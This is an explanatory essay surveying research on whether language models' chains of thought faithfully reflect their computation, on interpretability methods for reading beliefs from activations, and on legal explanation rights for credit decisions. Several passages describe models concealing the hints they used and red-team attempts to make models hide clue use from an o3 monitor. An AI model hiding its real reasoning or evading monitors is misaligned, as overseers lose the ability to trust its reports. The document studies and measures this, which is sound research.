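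Some larger models now benefit from filler tokens without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that dots raised DeepSeek V3's score on a two-step task about letters from 61 to 70 per cent. Kimi K2's score on an addition task rose from 27.3 to 35.6 per cent when fifty counting tokens came before the answer. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense because a token can take in information only from earlier tokens. So a model can do useful computation while the visible text is meaningless, and presumably also while the text is about something else.

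### Valid, used and true

A chain of thought is valid if each step follows from the question and the earlier steps, used if it helps to cause the answer, and true if it correctly describes what caused the answer. It can have any two of these properties without the third. "Faithful" usually means true in this sense, but some experiments on faithfulness test whether the text is valid or used instead.

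Suppose a model reads that all whales are mammals and that Moby is a mammal. It writes "so Moby is a whale", and that line causes it to answer that Moby is a whale. The text accurately describes how the model got its answer, but the inference is invalid.

Suppose a model gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas in a single forward pass, as Haiku seems to do. Suppose it also writes, before answering, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. The argument is valid and describes what happened, but the model had already reached the answer without using the text, so deleting the text wouldn't change the answer.

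A model's written reasoning can be valid and used by the model, yet untrue. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes an invented example. A model can't solve a problem but finds a clue that gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7 to get 23. The arithmetic is correct, and the model may well need the written steps, but the numbers came from the clue.

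### Hints that models don't mention

Researchers often test whether a model's written chain of thought is true by giving the model a hint. In an influential 2023 study, Turpin and others compared similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, such as a remark that the user suspects the answer is B. As *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, if a question affected the answer only through the text, runs with much the same text should end in the same answer. Turpin and others found that the biasing feature changed the answers, although none of the texts mentioned it.

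Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiple-choice questions that it had previously got wrong, along with a clue to the right answer. If the model then answered correctly, the researchers assumed that it had used the clue, and they checked whether this appeared in its chain of thought. The clues included a statement that a Stanford professor favoured option A, made-up data about the question that contained its answer, and the code of a grading program that accepted only A. According to METR, Anthropic counted 60 per cent of the chains of thought as faithful when the clue was the professor's opinion and none when it was the grading code.

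METR repeated the test on the same model and got the same results, within the margin of error, but it also found a flaw in the test. The model may have guessed the right answer on its second try without using the clue, so it would have had no clue use to mention. When METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 questions twice without any clue, the model corrected 16 of its 52 wrong answers the second time. If a model usually ignores the clue, as this one did with many of METR's clues, lucky guesses could make up a large share of the cases that researchers count as unfaithful.

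In a follow-up study published in April 2025, Anthropic's researchers tried to correct for guessing and still found that models often left out what they had relied on. METR objects that the correction assumes every option is an equally likely guess, but a model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that failing to mention a hint isn't the same as being unfaithful. The usual test assumes that a network's internal computation could be written out as a series of steps, but any readable summary has to omit something. This objection is fair for small influences but less convincing when the hint determined the answer. A pupil who copies an answer from the back of the book and then writes out some working may not have written anything false, but the working will mislead her teacher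 about how she found the answer.

### Clues that are hard to use silently

METR's main experiment tests whether models also hide their use of clues that take some work to understand. Anthropic's clues were simple enough for a model to use in a single forward pass, so it had no need to write about them. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gives the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin sentence. The sentence has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. A model that can't count the characters in a single forward pass has to do some of the work in writing.

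To rule out lucky guesses, METR used difficult maths problems with whole-number answers and kept only those that a model had failed all ten times it tried. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, and told the models to use the clues because they mostly ignored them otherwise. METR counted a text as faithful, in a relaxed sense, if the text acknowledged the clue or showed every major step from the clue to the answer. METR's example about the dream would pass because the model wrote out the arithmetic.

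In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing, METR found only three that may have failed even this relaxed test, though the models were much less reliable at acknowledging the clue outright. This fits what we know about the cups. If a calculation needs more dependent steps than one pass can perform, some intermediate result has to appear in the text, but a reader may not recognise it there.

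METR also gave the texts to OpenAI's o3, without showing it the clues, and asked whether the writer had solved the problem or used a clue. o3 caught 99.3 per cent of the cases in which a model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of honest solutions. It did almost as well with clues so easy that the models never needed to write about them, so a text that omits the clue can still differ recognisably from a real attempt at the problem.

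Professional testers then spent 119 hours looking for prompts that would make the models hide what they were doing. One prompt told the model to talk like a caveman who gets his answers from the stars. Its response described counting stars but also included the remainder of 56,892 divided by 100. The testers never reliably got the models to hide their work on hard clues, and the odd style of the texts made them easier for o3 to spot.

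These results are good evidence that an untrue text can still be informative. They bear more on what researchers call monitorability (how well an observer can identify some property of a model's behaviour) than on faithfulness. METR cautions that the clues were artificial, that the models were instructed to use them, and that the testers tried prompting the models to hide their work but not training them to do so. METR also expects simple influences to leave little trace. For example, a model that is biased against some group may not need to write anything about that bias when it reviews job applications.

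### Search records from the wrong maze

The validity of a long chain of thought is hard to judge because people can read the same rambling passage in several ways. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to write text that a program can check. They work with Subbarao Kambhampati, the critic of claims about AI reasoning mentioned earlier. Their models had about 380 million parameters and learned only to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid.

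The researchers solved 500,000 training mazes with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of squares to explore and always picks the square $n$ with the lowest value of

$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to $n$, and $h(n)$ is the number of steps from $n$ to the goal if there were no walls. If one square is four steps from the start and another six from the goal, it scores 10, and A* explores it before a square that scores 12. The program writes a line each time it adds a square to the list or finishes with one. The models learned to write a record of this kind, followed by a path. A checker rejected any record that contained an impossible step, such as one into a wall.

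One model, trained on mazes without loops, solved 79.9 per cent of new mazes of the same type, and 97.7 per cent of its correct paths came after a valid record. Another model, trained on mazes that can contain loops, solved 56.2 per cent, and 81.1 per cent of its correct paths came after a valid record. In a separate test on mazes that took longer to search than any in the training set, nearly half of the correct paths in the hardest group came after an invalid record.

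So a model can give the right answer after an invalid record. But the checker would fail a record of thousands of tokens for a single bad step, and the model may have used the rest. We also can't judge from the percentages how closely validity and success go together, because they don't include how often wrong paths followed valid records.

Valmeekam and colleagues then paired each training maze with the search record of a different maze but kept the correct path. A model trained on these swapped records solved 83.3 per cent of the loop-free mazes, although none of the search records it produced was valid. A model trained on paths alone solved 10 per cent. On one type of cave-like maze that neither model had trained on, swapping the records raised the score from 62.1 to 95.4 per cent. The researchers report largely similar results from Qwen3 8B, a larger model already trained on ordinary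 text.

To explain why the record of the wrong maze helps, Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning, since models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped records did worse than models trained on only one kind. The swapped records might also work like Pfau's dots and give the model more room to compute, but these experiments don't test that.

The model trained on correct records may still have used them. It is a different network from the one trained on swapped records, and networks with similar scores can work differently, as networks that do addition seem to. To find out, someone would have to change the record before the model writes its path and see whether the path changes.

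Developers often train reasoning models further by rewarding correct answers, whatever text came before. When Valmeekam and colleagues did this to the model trained on mazes with loops, its score rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the validity of its records fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. The other model's records stayed about 98 per cent valid, so this training doesn't always make the records less valid. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts such training gives models much incentive to write faithfully.

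### Steps that make no difference

The hint and maze experiments don't measure how much of its own text a model uses. In a 2025 study described in Quanta, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, examined how leading open reasoning models answered maths questions. They estimated that 30 to 60 per cent of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answer. Removing half of the steps hardly affected the models' performance.

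A step can be useful even if removing it wouldn't change the answer. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total could have skipped the second addition, but it would have mattered if the totals had differed. Similarly, if a text states an intermediate result twice, removing either copy changes nothing, although the model needs one of them. So we can't conclude from the estimate that 30 to 60 per cent of a text is decoration, let alone that the rest is.

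In 2023, Lanham and others proposed measuring faithfulness by how much a model depends on its chain of thought. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, they tested models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters and found that one with 13 billion scored higher than both smaller and larger ones. Perhaps the small models couldn't make good use of the text and the large ones often didn't need it. A mathematician who writes out 7 × 8 = 56 for her students doesn't depend on writing it down, but that doesn't make her explanation dishonest. Dependence measures whether a model uses the text, so we need other evidence to know whether the text is true.

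### Whether to call it reasoning

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that researchers should call the text a model writes before its answer "intermediate tokens" instead of reasoning or thinking. They accept that this text improves answers and sometimes makes sense to a reader, but they think it may make sense only because the model was trained on human writing. They say we should check the answer itself and never trust it because the text before it looks reasonable.

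One of their targets is an "aha moment" that DeepSeek's developers reported in R1's text. A person who says "aha" has usually just noticed something, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the model has no such internal state, and that the next forward pass differs only in having one more token as input. This conclusion seems premature. Something in the activations made "aha" a likely token at that point, and it could have been a representation of a mistake earlier in the text. We can't tell from the word alone, but a researcher could look for such a representation.

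Their evidence about readers is stronger. In one study, people who saw a model's text or a summary of it were more likely to accept its answer, even when the answer was wrong. In another, R1's long, meandering texts were the most useful for training smaller models, but people rated them the hardest to interpret. The length of a text can also mislead people. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long records when the start and the goal were in open space with no walls, a problem A* would solve almost at once.

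Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the text works as an addition to the prompt. For a task $T$, there may be some extra text $A$ that makes a correct answer more likely:

$P(\text{correct} \mid T + A) > P(\text{correct} \mid T)$

On this account, $A$ doesn't have to make sense to a person. In his interview with Quanta, Kambhampati compared it to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, when the words barely matter. But the words do matter in the cups example, where the most useful text to add is the position of the ball after each swap. Text can improve the prompt because it is a correct intermediate result, so calling it an addition to the prompt doesn't show that it isn't reasoning.

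Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI is dismissive of this research. He told Quanta that he would put "scientific" in "big, big air quotes" when describing the critical papers of summer 2025, and that discussing what models can do is more productive. Kambhampati also admires results such as the unit distance proof, but he doubts that the text a model writes on the way to an answer describes how it got there. A valid proof can't settle whether it does.

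Bubeck has a better case for newer models. The experiments with mazes and dots relied mainly on small models trained for a single task, and everyone Quanta interviewed accepted that negative results from smaller, open models may not apply to the leading ones. That is a reason to repeat the experiments on the leading models, but it isn't evidence that their chains of thought are faithful.

METR and Kambhampati and colleagues both regard the text as a tool that helps the model, and both warn against taking it at face value. But METR concludes that people should read the text, because when a model needs it for a difficult task, the text usually contains signs of what the model used it for. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on the text for safety until there is better evidence that it corresponds to the model's computation. METR's results are some evidence of that kind,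 at least for tasks that a model can't do without writing.

Whether the text is reasoning, a report or an aid depends on the case. When a model writes down where the ball is after each swap and uses what it wrote, the text is all three, but a row of dots is only an aid.

### Whether a model acts on its explanations

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) goes further than Kambhampati, arguing that the outputs of language models systematically lack a basing relation, the link between a belief or action and the reasons actually behind it. His evidence comes from two engineering tasks. In one, a language model tried to make a program run faster by choosing instructions for a compiler, the software that translates the program for the processor. The model could see only indirect measurements of the hardware's behavior. In the other, it adjusted the settings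 for training a neural network and could see directly whether the training was going well.

On each attempt, the model stated a hypothesis and chose an action. Chacón Sartori counted how often the action improved the result and how often the measurements changed as the hypothesis predicted. In the compiler task, 72 per cent of the actions worked, but only 41 per cent of the hypotheses matched the measurements. In the training task, 60 per cent of the actions worked and 90 per cent of the hypotheses matched.

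For example, the model tried to speed up one program by reducing cache misses, which happen when the processor doesn't find data in its fast memory. The program got about 1 per cent faster at best, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed. In the training task, the model correctly worked out that a change of training method had made the network unstable. But its remedy failed, and the network's error score rose from 0.77 to 1.17. Chacón Sartori concludes that the model's successes in the first task didn't come from the explanations it gave, and that explaining the problem correctly in the training task didn't lead it to a solution.

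But people can act on a false explanation and succeed. In the nineteenth century, people drained marshes to get rid of the bad air they believed caused malaria. This reduced malaria because the mosquitoes that spread it breed in marshes. Their explanation was wrong, but it was still their reason for draining the marshes. People can also act on a correct explanation and fail. A doctor may correctly diagnose an infection and prescribe an antibiotic that doesn't work. Chacón Sartori replies that a good doctor knows when she can't treat a disease, while the model is equally confident every time. That may be so, but the doctor would have acted on her diagnosis whether or not she was confident that the treatment would work.

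The figures don't support the general claim either. If both percentages cover the same attempts, at least half of the attempts in the training task had both a matching hypothesis and a successful action (60 + 90 − 100 = 50). Nothing in these results suggests that the model wasn't acting on its hypothesis in those cases.

Chacón Sartori sometimes uses "basing" in a stronger sense, which requires a correct action to come from a correct explanation. The faster program fails that standard, and he is right to call its success lucky. The case is a useful warning that an effective action doesn't confirm the explanation that comes with it. But he accepts that two tasks can only establish that such failures are possible, which doesn't show that language models systematically lack a basing relation.

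As in Davidson's example of the vegetables, we have to know which reason made the difference. An experimenter could replace the model's hypothesis before it chooses an action, for instance by changing "too many cache misses" to a diagnosis that calls for a different compiler instruction. If the model then chose that instruction, that would be evidence that it acts on what it writes. If it made the same choice whatever the hypothesis, its stated reason would probably not be its actual one. It could still have had a reason it didn't write down, like the juror who disliked the defendant's face.

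## Reading propositions and reasons from activations

A reason that a model doesn't write down may still leave a trace in its activations. The circuit experiments were mostly about how a network gets from its input to its output. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should also try to find out what the network is, in a broad sense, thinking. Chalmers also answered Putnam's argument about the rock, and his proposal raises a similar problem, since it is easy to confuse what is in a system with what an observer can read into it.

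### A log of thoughts

A propositional attitude is a state such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to rain. It combines a proposition (that it is raining) with an attitude towards it. Chalmers argues that we need to know both the proposition and the attitude. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A system that represents a war might believe that war has broken out, have war as a goal, or be supposing there is a war to see what would follow.

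People usually understand beliefs as mental states, so anyone who doubts that AI systems have minds will doubt that they have beliefs. Chalmers avoids this dispute by talking about generalised propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of raising it to 70.

Chalmers's main challenge to researchers is to build a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes. A chess program's log might list the goal of winning the game, then the judgement (confidence 0.8) that moving the queen to f8 wins, then the goal of moving the queen to f8. This log doesn't record that the first two entries led to the third, though a reader will naturally assume they did. Chalmers suggests recording such connections through what he calls reason logging, in which a support link would join an earlier attitude to a later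 one whenever the earlier one played a substantial role in forming it.

A complete log of a system's attitudes would never end, because anyone who believes that Moby is a whale arguably also believes that he is a whale or a teapot, a whale or a bus, and so on. Chalmers therefore considers logging only the attitudes active at a given moment, which in a neural network would be in the activations.

To fill in the log, we need a theory of which internal states have which contents. In 1974 David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what he believes, desires and means. Nobody knows that much about a brain. Researchers can record every weight and activation in an artificial network, but they still lack the theory. Chalmers finds two main principles in philosophers' theories of content. One is that a state represents what it carries information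 about, so a neuron that fires when there is a cat represents cats. The other is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it, so a state represents cats if it makes the system talk about cats or look for them. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. The use principle often leaves it unclear exactly what a state represents, so philosophers increasingly combine the two.

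### Tree rings and Othello boards

Researchers often look for contents with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, but a probe may find information that the network doesn't use. A forester can tell a tree's age from its rings, but the tree doesn't use them to keep track of its age. The tree also can't be wrong about its age, even if it grows two rings in one year and the forester overestimates how old it is.

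Chalmers describes an experiment that goes further. Kenneth Li and others trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes to tell from its activations whether, for example, there was a black tile on square e4. When researchers changed those activations to the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile there, so it was using the state that the probes had detected. It also makes sense to say that the altered state was wrong, because the square still had a black tile and the network played as if it didn't.

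Harding (2024) makes this possibility of error a condition for representation. Chalmers sees it more as a test that any theory of content should pass, and a theory based on correlation alone fails it. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes responds to other bridges. As with Kripke's quus, correlation can't settle whether this is a mistake or whether the feature represents something like "famous bridge" and is right every time.

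### Truth probes and belief

A thought log would be easier to build if a network had one internal marker for everything it treats as true. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones using a model's activations as it processed them. But *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2024) found that such probes often fail on negated sentences. A probe that correctly labels "Paris is the capital of France" as true should label "Paris is not the capital of France" as false. If the probe has instead learned whether "Paris", "capital" and "France" go together, it will do well on simple statements but mislabel their negations.

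This failure doesn't show that the model has no marker for truth, since a different probe might find one. Burns and others had tried another approach in 2022, searching for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite values, without telling the probe which statements were true. Truth behaves like this, but so do other properties. Adding "not" to a statement also tends to flip whether most people would agree with it.

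Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). The first is accuracy, meaning the state should mostly match the facts on subjects the model can be expected to know about. The second is coherence. If a model gives "Moby is a whale" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Moby is not a whale" about 0.1. The third is uniformity, meaning the same method of reading the state should work across subjects such as whales, capitals and chemistry. The fourth is use, meaning the model's behaviour should depend on the state.

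Accuracy is a requirement even though beliefs can be false, because if a supposed belief state matched the facts no better than chance, we would have little reason to think it was about those facts. The conditions work best together, since a probe or direction can meet some and fail others. A probe that fails on "not" violates coherence, for example, and a direction that tracks popular opinion could be coherent and fairly accurate without being what the model relies on.

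A model could meet all four conditions without inferring anything. It might have learned from three separate sentences that all whales are mammals, that Moby is a whale and that Moby is a mammal. The three beliefs would be accurate and coherent, and the model might use each of them, but it wouldn't have inferred the third from the other two.

### Neurons that speak for a proposition

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) offer a method that deals directly with reasons, and they present it as a first step in Chalmers's programme. They treat reasons as something like forces. For example, black clouds count in favour of rain with a certain strength, a dry forecast counts against it, and the two add up. Their method assigns each neuron a strength for how much it counts for or against any proposition about the input.

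Researchers first choose a set of possible situations, which Hornischer and Leitgeb call worlds. For a network that reads handwritten digits, these could be images with their correct labels. The neuron's activations on all the images form its reasons vector, $x$. Someone who starts with probabilities $b$ for the worlds and treats the neuron as evidence should update the probability of a proposition $A$ to

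$b * x(A) = \dfrac{\sum_{k \in A} e^{x_k} b_k}{\sum_k e^{x_k} b_k}$

where $x_k$ is the neuron's activation in world $k$. The strength with which the neuron speaks for $A$ is half the logarithm of the factor by which this update multiplies the odds of $A$.

Suppose there are only four images, all equally likely at the start, and a neuron responds to them as follows.

| Image | Activation | $e^{\text{activation}}$ | New probability |
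|---|---|---|---|
| Thick 3 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 |
| Thin 3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Thick 7 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Thin 7 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

The probability that the image shows a 3 rises from 0.5 to 0.88, so the odds go from 1 to about 7.39. The neuron's strength for "this is a 3" is half the natural logarithm of 7.39, which is 1. Its strength for "this is a 7" is −1. The same neuron also has a strength of 0.5 for "the strokes are thick", so the method allows a neuron to have more than one meaning. To interpret a group of neurons, Hornischer and Leitgeb add the neurons' vectors.

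But the calculation doesn't depend on what the neuron does to the rest of the network. If we cut all its outgoing connections, its activations and strengths would stay the same. The researcher also chooses the starting probabilities, and the method doesn't require the network to represent how likely the four images are. The propositions, too, depend on which facts the researcher includes in the worlds. Hornischer and Leitgeb mention that a world could include who wrote the digit. If left-handed people wrote most of the 3s in the sample, the neuron would count as a reason for "a left-handed person wrote this", although nobody trained the network to identify writers.

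So by themselves, the strengths describe reasons that an observer can read off the network. Black clouds give us a reason to expect rain, but the clouds don't have that reason. For the network to have the reason, its later parts would have to respond to the neuron as evidence.

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested this on LeNet, a classic network that they trained to recognise digits with over 99 per cent accuracy. They computed the strengths from 1,024 test images. Then they ran images of a given digit and reversed the activity of the twenty neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit. The network changed its answer every time for every digit except 1. This is weak evidence that the computed strengths are right, because reversing any twenty neurons might change the answer. In a harder test, they ran images of other digits and reversed the twenty neurons that counted most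 strongly for the target digit. For seven of the ten targets, the network then gave the target digit about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a random guess.

The second result suggests that later layers treat these neurons somewhat as the strengths predict. But it describes what groups of neurons do in general, and doesn't establish whether a given neuron was among the network's reasons for calling a particular image a 3. Similarly, the juror had good evidence against the defendant but voted because of the defendant's face.

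### The words a model is disposed to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), published by Anthropic in July 2026, studies larger models and looks for unspoken thoughts in a different way. Gurnee and colleagues compare part of a model's activity to the global workspace described in a theory of the human brain. The theory holds that most mental processing happens in specialised systems without our awareness, and that we become conscious of something when it enters a shared space that many systems can read. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) counted more than 200 uses of the word "conscious" in the paper. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, and their evidence about reasoning doesn't depend on the answer.

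They looked for states that a model is disposed to put into words. Their tool is the Jacobian lens, named after the mathematical term for a table that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate

$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\dfrac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the model's vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is its last-layer vector at the same or a later token $t'$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a thousand texts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary.

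Suppose raising one internal number by 0.01 raises the later score for "spider" by 0.03 in one text and by 0.01 in another. The average effect across the two texts is 2 per unit, so if that number is 1.5 in a new text, it adds 3 to the score for "spider", ignoring some rescaling. Averaging matters because an effect in a single text might be specific to that text. A high score means the activation would tend to make the model say "spider" at some point, though the model may never say it in this text.

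Typically, around 25 of these word directions are noticeably active at each token. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activity that such small combinations of directions can express. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. It has meaningful content only in the middle layers, from a little over a third of the way through the model until shortly before the output.

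### Swapping a spider for an ant

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activation, leaving the rest unchanged, the model answered 6.

They repeated this on fifty questions that need an unspoken intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top-ranked answer in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The experiment goes beyond the Dallas circuit by measuring success over a set of questions.

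The direction for "ant" might already contain a bit of "6", in which case the swap would be changing the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared the intermediate swap with swapping the answers themselves. The intermediate swap took effect at layers about 17 per cent earlier, as expected if the model works out the animal first and the number of legs later.

They also tested whether these word directions affect the answer more than the rest of the concept's representation does. For ninety questions, they found the intermediate concept with a method that doesn't use the lens, then split the result into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when they stopped the concept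 from re-entering the J-space.

Another experiment shows that a model may not use a content in a task even when the lens can read it there. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the lens found "Spanish" about equally often whatever the task. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model identified the passage as French, and it named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. To do this, the model must have used information about the language other than the "Spanish" that the lens found.

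The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks the lines in about the right place, so it must keep track of their length. Yet the lens shows no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties makes no difference. When the model is asked how long a line is, the numbers appear, and the same swap changes its answer from 46 to 65. A log made with the lens would therefore include some contents that the model doesn't use for the task and omit some that it does.

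Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version, accuracy on the two-step questions fell nearly to zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and find answers in a passage. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered at once, presumably because the written steps contained the intermediate results.

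### What outsiders made of it

Anthropic asked several outside experts to comment, including Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he says he is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results. He considered a simpler explanation, in which a prompt about the capital of the country that makes champagne activates a general "Frenchness" and, in parallel, the idea of a capital. The two would combine to produce "Paris" without the model first identifying France. Nanda thinks the difference in layers makes this unlikely for Anthropic's models.

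Using a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda's own team reproduced some findings, including one about translation, but not those on poetry or arithmetic. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate, as the simpler explanation predicts. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, and he acknowledges that his team may have made mistakes or that Qwen may be less capable. Still, the best evidence for the two steps comes from models whose weights only Anthropic can examine.

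In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They also list ways the model differs from the brain, such as having almost no activity that sustains itself by feeding back into the same circuits.

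The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much more critical. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, he argues that a workspace theory reduced to what a system can report is scientifically trivial. In *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he adds that the lens offers little new, since an older, simpler one already finds much of the same structure, as the paper itself acknowledges. Hoel may be right about consciousness, but his objection is weaker against the claims about reasoning. The lens picks out "ant" as something the model might say, and that definition doesn't guarantee that inserting "ant" will make the model say "6".

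### From a list of contents to an inference

The lens produces a list of words, which Gurnee and colleagues say may be too simple a description of what the model represents. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, the list doesn't show how they are related. Chalmers describes one way to recover some of that structure. Feng and others trained probes to find the names and countries in a model's activations, and another probe to find which name goes with which country. Together, the probes could read out propositions such as that Greg lives in Italy, though only in a small artificial setting.

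The lens also doesn't show the model's attitude towards what it is representing. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens, though the model presumably didn't believe anything about oranges. A topic also appeared more often when the model was told to ignore it than when the instructions didn't mention it, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. So a word in the lens could belong to a judgement, a supposition or a thought that the model was told not to have.

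Even if researchers solved both problems and could log every judgement in causal order, they would still have to show that one judgement was inferred from another. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42 in later layers, and finally the answer, 49. We read this list as adding, doubling and adding again because we have seen the prompt, but a model that added 21 to itself would produce the same list, and so would one that had memorised that 42 often follows 21.

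Adding an entry such as "twice 21 is 42" wouldn't help, because it would only put another proposition in the log, like the lines Achilles kept adding to his notebook. As Chalmers describes them, support links aren't enough either, because an earlier attitude can play a substantial role in forming a later one through the wrong kind of causal chain. For example, the woman who knocked a book off the shelf in her excitement about Moby would get a support link from "Moby is a whale" to "Moby is a mammal".

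We can check that 42 is twice 21 without knowing what happened in the model. But if we want to say that the model inferred 42 from 21, the relation between them has to make a difference to what the model does. We can't establish this from a single log, but a series of interventions can provide evidence. If replacing 21 with 22 changed the next entry to 44, and replacing it with 30 changed the entry to 60, the step would be following the doubling rule over that range. The swaps on animals and countries are evidence of this kind. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China, the same replacement could make the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. In trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swaps succeeded 76 times out of 192, or 101 times at double strength.

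This is much better than a list in causal order, since the later content changes in the way that facts about the earlier content require. But the support in these cases comes from facts the model has stored, such as that ants have six legs. In the whale argument, the support comes from how the premises fit together. A test would have to change how they fit together while keeping their contents as similar as possible. One prompt could say that all wugs are blickets and Moby is a wug, and another that all blickets are wugs and Moby is a wug. The lens might find the same words in both. If the model concludes that Moby is a blicket only in the first case, something besides those words caused the difference, and researchers could look for it. If it draws the conclusion in both cases, we have no reason to think that it did so in the first because the premises there support it.

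## What transparency claims promise, from credit scores to reasoning traces

A customer whom a computer has turned down for a contract can ask the company why, and in Europe she has a legal right to an answer, though she can't test the model herself by swapping activations. She, an engineer studying a circuit and a safety team reading a chain of thought might all say they want to see the system's reasoning, but she may need something quite different from what the others are looking for.

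### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so the refusal must have baffled her.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't provided it. The court enforcing this finding wasn't sure what the company had to hand over, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in February 2025 in case C-203/22.

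The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data it used and how. It might do this by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. Sending her the algorithm isn't enough, because that isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. In the judgment itself, the Court rejected a detailed description of every step for the same reason.

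Suppose a credit score starts at 500, adds 3 points for each month at the current address and subtracts 40 for each late payment, and the pass mark is 550. A customer with 20 months and one late payment gets 500 + 60 − 40 = 520 and fails. She could work with a formula this short, but a real one might have hundreds of terms. A list of every step the computer took would be even longer, and she would struggle to find the late payment in it. It would help her more to learn that she would have passed without the late payment (560) or after ten more months at the same address (550). She could then have the record corrected if the late payment is an error, or argue that one late payment shouldn't count for so much.

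An explanation like this covers how the result depends on the data but leaves out the process in between. A machine that looked each customer up in an enormous table of all possible customers, like Block's tape of conversations, could have the same pass mark and give the same results. So CK could get this kind of explanation without anyone learning how the machine works inside. But the explanation has to be true. A sensible reason that played no part in the refusal isn't a principle the company applied.

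It also matters which changes the company mentions. If it tells the customer in our example only about the late payment, she won't learn that frequent moves count against people, which she might consider unfair.

The CJEU ruled that a company claiming that such information contains trade secrets must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't deny access as a general rule just because a trade secret is at stake. A formula that would be useless to CK might therefore still be useful to a court with an expert to read it.

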